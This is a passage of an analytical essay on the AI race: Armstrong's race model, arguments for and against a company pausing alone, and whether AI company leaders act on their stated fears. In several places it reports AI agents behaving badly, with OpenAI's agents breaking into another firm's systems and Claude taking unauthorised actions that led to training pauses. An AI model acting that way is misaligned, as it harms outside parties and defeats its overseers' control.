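Armstrong and colleagues then worked out what happens when teams know more. With *µ* at 2 and enmity at its maximum of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

Surprisingly, knowledge about capability can increase the danger. When a team knows only its own capability, weak teams realise that they are weak and take greater risks. When everybody's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but its safety level is only its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, *e*. If it kept more safety, the second team would have a reason to cut corners and overtake it. At maximum enmity, a leader ahead by 0.5 runs a 50% risk of disaster, and a leader ahead by only 0.1 runs a 90% risk.

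Some combinations reverse these patterns. If skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams makes disaster less likely, because a weak team seldom beats many others. With *µ* at 10, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five. And when enmity and *µ* are both low, teams that know everybody's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

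In this model, if one of five teams left for good and nobody knew anybody's capability, the risk in the table would fall from 60% to 50%. That is evidence against the idea that a company always does harm by withdrawing. The effect of a temporary pause depends on the company's place in the race. AI companies publish test results for their models, so each has a fair idea of where the others stand. Under those conditions, if the leader pauses until the second company has almost caught up, the race in the model becomes closer and more dangerous. If the second company pauses, the leader gets further ahead and can take more care over safety. The leading company therefore has a better excuse for continuing than any of its competitors.

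Enmity matters even more than the number of teams. If it falls from 1 to 0.5, the risk for five teams that know nothing drops from 60% to 20%. A leader who tells his staff that a rival's victory would be a catastrophe is describing high enmity, and may be increasing it. He could be right about the rival, but if each company exaggerates how bad the others would be, the race becomes more dangerous than it would be if they judged each other accurately.

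The model assumes a single race with a single winner and leaves out governments. Its teams differ in skill but not in their attitude to risk, so it cannot show what happens when an unusually careful company leaves. Its results about knowledge cover only knowledge of capability, so they are not an argument against having evaluators check a company's safety work. Armstrong and colleagues also noted that secrecy can interfere with building trust, which an agreement would need.

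### What a company can do from the front

Karnofsky told Wiblin that a competitive frontier company can reduce risk in three ways. It can develop safety measures cheap enough for others to copy, put pressure on rivals by hiring away their staff, as in Amodei's Race to the Top, and study its own powerful models and publish what it finds. His examples of safety measures include Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that make it much harder to trick a model into giving dangerous help, and a limit on how fast data can leave the company's network, which makes model weights harder to steal.

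These benefits are real, and some depend on having advanced models. Nobody can study how a frontier model behaves in everyday use without having one that people use. But a company that pauses keeps its existing models and customers. Those models remain near the frontier for some months, and the company can go on studying them, publishing results and recruiting.

Amodei makes a similar concession in a footnote to his November essay, where he writes that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead, only less powerfully. In the main text he denies that the Race to the Top means rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. On this account, a company loses influence gradually as it falls behind, which is a reason to avoid a long decline but only a weak reason to refuse a pause of two or three months.

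Karnofsky's approach is also limited because companies copy safety measures most readily when those measures require little sacrifice. He presents this as the key to the whole method, but a pause requires a large sacrifice. A company could spend years in the lead, spreading better filters and security practices through the industry, without bringing a joint pause any closer.

Staying in front also does harm, as Amodei admits, because the leader's progress speeds up its followers. They can copy its published research, train on its models' answers, and use its success to persuade investors that they can do the same. If the effect is large, a leader that pauses also slows its followers, just as an American slowdown might slow China.

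How much a leader's pause would slow its followers depends on how many leaders there are. When one company is far ahead, its followers have nobody else to copy, but when several are within a few months of each other, as Amodei says they are now, followers can copy whichever is still working. The objection was therefore stronger a few years ago than now, and it is still stronger against a joint decision to race than against any one company's decision to continue. Wiblin suggested in the interview that the leaders of the few companies active around 2019 might have slowed down in response to each other. Karnofsky partly agreed, but thought people would not have done much with the extra time.

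Amodei replies that Anthropic's good influence outweighs the acceleration, making the world safer than it would be without the company. He also believes that carefully built AI will be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. Nobody can check the first belief, because nobody can observe a world without Anthropic. The argument about defence is more concrete, but it requires only that careful companies have AI strong enough to defend against the careless ones, not that they be first.

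### A pause as evidence

The claim that a lone pause would persuade nobody is the easiest of the five to doubt. A company that warns of danger and keeps training might be sincere or might be advertising how powerful its products are, but it is harder to dismiss if it gives up revenue to stop. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that the danger is serious, and believes that a company is three times as likely to pause if the danger is serious as if it is not. After seeing a pause, the official should raise that estimate to about 43%. A warning that the company would have issued in either case should leave it at 20%.

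Critics of the companies have asked for this kind of evidence. If a company had taken up David Sacks's dare to slow down without waiting for the government, it would have weakened his charge of regulatory capture, though he might have found another explanation. Rivals can respond too. Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed pacing in September, before Anthropic had delayed anything.

Public distrust gives some support to Karnofsky's prediction that people would think a company that paused alone was deluded. Olson (2026) observed in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that few people really trust the industry or the safety advocates who come from inside it. Sceptics could say the company paused because it was short of chips or its last training run had gone badly. Cheng (2026) wrote in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* that other forces were still pushing for acceleration even when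 the major companies agreed to slow down. An official who already wants faster progress may treat a pause as one company's problem.

Distrust weakens a company's words more than its sacrifices, though, so it is partly a reason to pause and not just talk. A short pause sacrifices little, so outsiders can dismiss it as publicity. A long pause is convincing because the company might lose its place at the front, but losing that place would leave it with less to bargain with.

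There may be a middle course. Askell and colleagues suggest that rivals open up to one another in small steps, so that nobody gains much by cheating at any one step. A company could treat a pause the same way. It could stop for two months, let outsiders confirm it, and promise to extend the pause only if another leading company joined. If nobody did, it could resume work. With its closest competitors a few months behind, it would probably still be at or near the front, and it would have learned something about whether its rivals were willing to pause if others did.

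## Do the leaders act as if they believe what they say?

If a company paused for two months to see whether its rivals would join, it would also show how seriously it took its own warnings. No company has done exactly that, but their halts, lobbying and product launches can be compared with what their leaders say.

The most common reason leaders give for not pausing is that a rival would carry on. This reason may be decisive, meaning the company would stop if the rival did. It may be merely convenient, meaning the leader believes it but the company would carry on even if the rival stopped. Or it may be a pretext, meaning the leader does not believe it and uses it because it sounds better than the real reason.

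| Conduct | If the reason is decisive | If it is convenient | If it is a pretext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private messages | The same reason, with thoughts about what would let the company stop | The same reason, mixed with money, credit or control | Other reasons |
| Restraint that costs something | Short delays alone, longer ones if rivals match them | Delays that are cheap, or that follow an accident | Delays for show |
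| Rules that bind every company | Support, even for rules that would cost his own company most | Support for rules in general, objections to most actual bills | Quiet opposition |
| After rivals promise to slow down | His company slows too | It waits for somebody else to go first | It takes the chance to catch up |

Support for rules is the best of these tests, because a law that restrains every company removes the excuse that rivals would carry on. It works less well for a leader who worries only about China. An American law would not bind Chinese companies, so he could oppose it without contradicting himself. It is also easier to spot a pretext than to tell whether a reason is decisive or just convenient, because a leader would act much the same in either case until rivals stopped, which they have not done.

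### What OpenAI's founders wrote in private

Most of the private evidence comes from one lawsuit, which made years of the OpenAI founders' emails public. Musk put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years and later accused Altman and Brockman of secretly turning it into a moneymaking business. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict did not settle whether the founders had meant what they said about their mission.

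The most relevant email is from 25 May 2015, before OpenAI existed. Altman told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a Manhattan Project for AI and added that they would obviously "aggressively support all regulation". The full exchange is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

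Altman made the argument about rivals in private almost eight years before the open letter. He had no AI company to defend then, so he did not invent the argument to excuse one. But he was using it to propose starting one, so it was convenient from the beginning. He relied on it less in public, and his reply to the open letter in 2023 did not mention Google. By then OpenAI was ahead, so it could not easily argue that it had to build AI before somebody else did.

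A month after that first email, Altman suggested waiting until the new laboratory was under way to release a letter about regulation. He would add a message that, now they were doing this, he had been thinking about "what sort of constraints the world needs". Musk replied, "Agree on all." Altman may have thought the letter would carry more weight from people who were building AI. But both men thought the technology dangerous, and they chose to start building it before they asked for rules.

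The leaders did plan some restraint. In a November 2015 email that OpenAI later published, Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. The rule would have covered release but not development, much like Anthropic's decision a decade later to withhold Mythos.

OpenAI's founders also gave different reasons for openness in private and in public. In January 2016 a correspondent warned Musk that publishing AI research openly could increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told the other founders that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. Until then, he wrote, sharing everything was the right strategy "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered, "Yup." Two months later, a fact checker from Wired asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. Brockman replied that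 this was the best way to benefit the world for now, but that it might not be later. He did not mention recruitment, though the founders probably believed both reasons.

Musk's private messages leave little doubt that he feared DeepMind. In 2016 he wrote that it was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* lists several similar later messages. In December 2016 he worried that making OpenAI a non-profit might have been a mistake, because "Sense of urgency is not as high". In February 2018 his associate Shivon Zilis urged him to find a way to slow Hassabis down, and he doubted that he could do so meaningfully.

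Musk's fear was real, and it made him want to go faster. When a young safety researcher at OpenAI warned him at a staff meeting that a race could be unsafe, Musk called him a "jackass", according to trial coverage in The Mendocino Voice (2026). He also wanted to be in charge. In September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever told Musk he had shown during their negotiations that absolute control was "extremely important" to him. They pointed out that he feared Hassabis might create an AI dictatorship, yet Musk's own proposal would let Musk become a dictator if he chose to.

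In July 2017 Musk wrote that China would do whatever it took to obtain what OpenAI developed, and that this was "Maybe another reason to change course". Brockman agreed, and sketched a path from a non-profit to a for-profit business and eventually a government project. The founders were already discussing how to raise far more money, so China appears to have been an additional reason for the change.

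In the same September email, Brockman and Sutskever told Altman that they could not fully trust his judgement. "Your stated reasons have changed," they wrote, and they asked whether artificial general intelligence was truly his primary motivation. They were asking why he wanted to be chief executive, not why he wanted to build AI. But if people who worked with him every day could not tell what was driving him, outsiders are unlikely to work it out from podcasts. A year later Altman told Musk that he was not doing it for the money and was thinking of taking no equity.

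The emails show that Altman and Musk did not make up their worry about rivals for the public. They cannot show what would have made either man stop, because nobody had yet asked them to. The case revealed much less about Amodei, Hassabis, Pichai, Zuckerberg and Nadella, who may have written equally awkward messages that no court has made them hand over.

### Who has actually stopped anything

In 2026 two of the six companies held something back at a plausible cost to themselves.

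| Company | What it held back | For how long | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from April | General release of Mythos | Access was still limited in late June | The model's hacking ability, and later the government's orders |
| OpenAI, July and August | Parts of its training | Two weeks, and longer for some of its largest runs | Its agents' break-in, and the risk from its next model |
| Anthropic, summer | Riskier training and some security tests on unreleased models | Several weeks, and longer for some | Unauthorised actions by Claude |
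| OpenAI, September | A sale of shares to the public | Until 2027 at the earliest | Safety work, according to Altman |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Security and alignment |
| Anthropic, November | Use of each new frontier model in research on stronger ones | 14 days each time | An experiment |

Anthropic gave up sales by choosing to restrict Mythos. But the White House then blocked it from giving more companies access, Kahn (2026) reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*. In June the government also imposed limits on Fable 5, a version of Mythos with more safeguards. By the end of the month, the government had let Mythos back online for a limited group, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Those weeks are not evidence of whether Anthropic is sincere, because the company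 had no choice.

The order of events that June looks bad for Anthropic. According to The Next Web, the company filed papers for its share sale on 1 June, published its call for a coordinated slowdown on 5 June, and released Fable 5, which topped every major benchmark, on 9 June. Anthropic broke no promise, because it had offered to slow down only if its rivals did, and they had not. But a company that was just using its rivals as an excuse would have acted the same way.

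OpenAI's halt followed an accident in which its product broke into another firm's systems. The company stopped some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards, for two weeks. It then installed tools that alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity and pause the model automatically if nobody resolves the alert in time. Almost any company would stop for a while after such an accident, so the two weeks are weak evidence that OpenAI's leaders believe what they say. The longer hold on some of its largest runs is better evidence, because OpenAI was applying its policy to a model that had not yet hurt anyone. According to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026), OpenAI imposed the new controls partly because Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the attack, posed "critical" cybersecurity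 risks under the company's own rules.

Altman was also promoting Astra. In Washington in late July, he told reporters he had discussed the need to pace AI with White House officials, and said OpenAI had helped shape the employees' petition. But Axios' *AI's manifesto war* reports that his main subject in those meetings was what Astra could do. He could have been warning officials, selling to them, or both, since a briefing on a very powerful unreleased model serves either purpose.

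Anthropic stopped the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks in the summer, and disclosed this only on 1 September, when most of the work had resumed, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The delay counts in the company's favour, because a company that paused for publicity would have announced it at once. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing new features for a time. These changes were commercially costly for a company about to sell shares, though its own models' misbehaviour had prompted some of them.

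Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit that works on AI standards, called the two companies' pauses a good first step. He said in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) that the world needs predictable pacing that outsiders can verify, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". A company can end an ad hoc pause whenever it chooses, so rivals cannot plan around the pause or hold the company to it.

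The six-week delay in November is the most interesting case because no accident prompted it. Amodei called it "very substantial" in such a close race and said he would postpone the work further if necessary, according to Lotz. But the AI Futures Project's median estimate of the delay to dangerous capabilities is only two or three days, about 5 to 7% of the nominal six weeks.

That estimate implies a smaller sacrifice as well as a smaller benefit. If Anthropic reaches the next level of capability only a few days later, it has given up only a few days of its lead in research. It may lose more in sales, because customers have to wait for the next model.

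The 14-day wait sounds smaller than the six-week delay but could matter more. Lifland and his colleagues estimate that if Anthropic keeps to it throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, it will delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. That is at least roughly five times the effect of the six-week delay. But Anthropic calls the wait an experiment, so the company can drop it just when keeping it would be hardest.

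Anthropic announced both measures less than two weeks after its shares began trading. The timing could mean that Amodei was willing to disappoint his new shareholders immediately, or that he preferred to wait until they had bought shares. OpenAI's decision to stay private in 2026 is also ambiguous, since a company may delay a share sale for safety reasons or because it expects a better price later.

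Amodei wrote in November that outside evaluators had started work inside Anthropic. Letting them in sacrifices hardly any time, but it gives people who do not work for him a chance to catch the company breaking its word. A leader who was using safety as a pretext would be foolish to take that risk, unless he expected the evaluators to be friendly.

Rivals have matched some of this restraint, but not the delay in pretraining. OpenAI limited GPT-5.5, which was almost as capable as Mythos in tests, to selected partners, though to more of them than Anthropic did. The summer pauses overlapped, but each company was responding to its own models' behaviour. Some people in the industry credited the employees' petition, Nolan reports, and a popular commentator who posts as Roon hoped that next time companies would slow down before a loss of control rather than after. By early December, no other company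 had postponed a training run because Anthropic had.

### Rules that would bind everyone

Musk and Zuckerberg did badly on this test in May 2026. Trump was about to sign an executive order under which companies could choose to submit their most advanced models to security agencies up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they supported it. Kahn reports that Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg each called Trump to object. Trump postponed the signing indefinitely when some executives were already travelling to the ceremony. He said that America was leading China and he did not want to get in the way.

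The scheme was voluntary, so neither Musk nor Zuckerberg would have had to take part. Sacks reportedly feared that it would become a licensing system in practice and that a later administration would make it compulsory. That objection makes sense for someone who thinks AI should go faster, but it is awkward for Musk. He said in 2023 that he would pause advanced AI if he could, and compulsory testing would be a small step in that direction.

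Musk's record in California is better. A 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have made developers of the most expensive models follow safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and answer in court for catastrophic harm. Musk said the state should probably pass it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. After asking for changes, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed the milder SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. OpenAI instead urged Newsom to count companies as compliant if they followed federal or European arrangements. Newsom signed SB 53 that September.

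OpenAI's preference for federal over state rules would be easier to defend if federal rules had existed. Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, but Congress did not create one. In March 2025, OpenAI and Google asked the White House for a federal policy that would override state laws on frontier AI. Amodei publicly fought an attempt in Congress that year to block state AI laws without replacing them. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump weakened the states' rules by executive order in December.

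Political donations split along similar company lines. Brockman, giving as an individual and not for OpenAI, was among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political group launched in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Meta set up its own political groups. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The contrast is especially awkward at OpenAI, where Altman, the chief executive, was asking for rules while Brockman, the president, was helping to pay for a campaign against strict ones.

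Max Tegmark, whose institute wrote the 2023 letter, draws the harshest conclusion. In remarks that Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* reproduces, he argues that the companies stalled regulation for years and so created the race that they now say compels them to continue. He thinks the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. His criticism is fair to Meta, Google and OpenAI on SB 1047, but less fair to Anthropic, which gave that bill lukewarm support, fully supported SB 53, and dropped its own promise to pause partly because Washington had turned against regulation. Nobody knows, however, whether Newsom would have signed SB 1047 if all the companies had asked him to.

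### Sacks's dare and the charge of capture

David Sacks has accused Anthropic for more than a year of using safety to hurt its competitors. In October 2025, when he was Trump's AI adviser, he wrote that the company was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). When Amodei and Altman called for pacing in September 2026, Sacks told them to go ahead. He wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence "is for you to agree not to build ...". *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he refused to give them a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" in return, or an approval process that would replace product liability.

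Sacks was too quick to call the legal risk a pretence. His dare is fair when it concerns a single company, and Anthropic needed no waiver for its delay in November. But he told two competitors to agree with each other, and the consumers' lawsuit, filed within a week of his post, alleges that kind of agreement.

The cartel charge has some substance. A cartel profits by restricting output while its members keep their market shares, and Amodei said that coordinated pacing would not cost companies their commercial advantage. The conservative columnist Erick Erickson writes in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, never approved a new major carrier in 40 years. He fears that an AI agency would similarly protect Anthropic from new competitors. He adds that audits are a fixed cost that a large company can absorb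 but a start-up cannot. He discloses that Anthropic's Claude wrote nearly all of the column at his request, which does not affect the logic but is a reason to check the column's facts elsewhere.

Amodei answers, in an August post that Kahn quotes, that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down frontier companies while "*advantaging* smaller competitors". Many of the rules it has backed exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most advanced models. This answers most of the complaint about start-ups, but it does not help Meta, which is too large for any exemption, or a small company that hopes to become a large one.

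Support for testing does not show whether AI leaders believe what they say, because a sincere believer and a company seeking protection from competitors would both support it. Support for rules that would hurt Anthropic more than its weaker competitors is better evidence. One such rule is the waiting period of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed in November, since the company with the best model loses most by not using it. His other positions also suggest that he is sincere. According to Mowshowitz, he wants states to remain free to go further than federal law, and he does not want compliance with AI rules to protect companies from being sued. A company trying to capture its regulator would prefer one agency in Washington to fifty state legislatures, and it would ask for immunity from lawsuits. On liability, Amodei has in effect conceded what Sacks demanded.

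Sacks also objected that METR, the most likely evaluator, is too close to Anthropic's investors and staff. Whatever his motives, that concern should be addressed in practice. A government could choose the evaluators, or a company could admit two groups with different funders. MRC Free Speech America (2026) reported that in March 2026 Sacks conceded that Anthropic might be motivated by ideology rather than a desire to shut out competitors. If so, its leaders believe what they say, and his disagreement with them is about whether they are right.

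### Since the September endorsements

After Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed a slower pace in September, their companies kept launching and promising stronger models. On 18 November Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks. The testing firm Artificial Analysis said Google DeepMind's pace of releases was still accelerating. On 10 November Musk admitted that Grok 4.8, which xAI had not yet released, was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and predicted that Grok 5 would overtake it within two or three months. By October people outside OpenAI were using a version of Astra, the model family whose risks had helped delay training in the summer.

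Product launches are an imperfect measure of pace. A model that appears in November may have started training before September, and a company can release several versions of the same underlying work. Musk was also aiming to match a model that already existed, so succeeding would not have advanced the frontier much. A company that wanted the whole field to slow down could still try to catch up first, as Musk may have hoped to do in 2023. But none of the three companies said it had slowed its training in those months because of what its leader had endorsed, and companies usually publicize actions that reflect well on them.

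Some employees had already stopped believing their employers. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced on 8 September that he had left Anthropic because the industry was "gambling with our lives", and said neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

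Robinson's judgement should count for more than Coxon's, because his job was to know how OpenAI's safety work compared with its public account of it. The Patriot Post reports that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for no more than four months, and treats his resignation as part of a campaign to win regulation that favours the company. But publicly accusing Anthropic of recklessness would be unlikely to help it sell its shares. Neither resignation shows that a chief executive was insincere. Even if Robinson and Coxon were right that their companies were moving too fast, Amodei and Altman could honestly have believed that moving more slowly would only help somebody worse.

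### Leader by leader

Zuckerberg acts consistently with what he says. He says companies do not need to slow down together, and he has lobbied against even voluntary testing. He does not use competition from rivals as an excuse for continuing. In game theory, preferring that everyone continue rather than that everyone slow down is called deadlock. His sincerity does not reassure people who think he is wrong about the danger. Pichai's conduct also matches his words, since he tells his staff to move fast and Google does so.

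Hassabis is harder to judge because he no longer runs the laboratory. He has proposed a standards body whose rules would bind Google too, which is consistent with believing that rivals are the real obstacle. But Google's pace this autumn shows that his endorsement did not decide what the company did. Nadella and Suleyman have promised too little for anyone to check whether they have kept their promises.

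Musk's fear of rivals is genuine, but it has repeatedly led him to compete and seldom to hold back. He also has business reasons to want others to slow down. Downloads of xAI's chatbot fell by 60% between January and May 2026, and an outside analyst told TIME (2026) that the company was falling behind. The best evidence that he acts on what he says is his support for SB 1047, which would have applied to xAI as well, and the best evidence against it is his call to Trump in May.

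Altman did not invent the argument about rivals, but he now mostly argues that governments should decide. OpenAI has often opposed governments that tried to do so, at least at the state level, and has been friendlier to voluntary schemes, federal ones and those still under discussion. Its summer halts were real, and at least some of the restraint went beyond what the accident required. On this record, his argument looks more like a convenient one than a pretext, although a vote for a strict federal bill in 2027 would be a fairer test than anything so far.

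Amodei has the strongest record of the six. He has supported rules that would cost his own company money, let in outsiders who could embarrass it, and delayed a training run without waiting for anyone else to do the same. That would be odd behavior if his stated reasons were only a pretext. It is still unclear whether his fear of rivals is decisive, because everything Anthropic has chosen to give up has been small enough to leave it at or near the front. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, sometimes doesn't, and in some cases has little choice. The delayed training run is due to start in January 2027. If the security and alignment work isn't finished by then, Amodei will have to choose between his schedule and his promise to postpone the run again.
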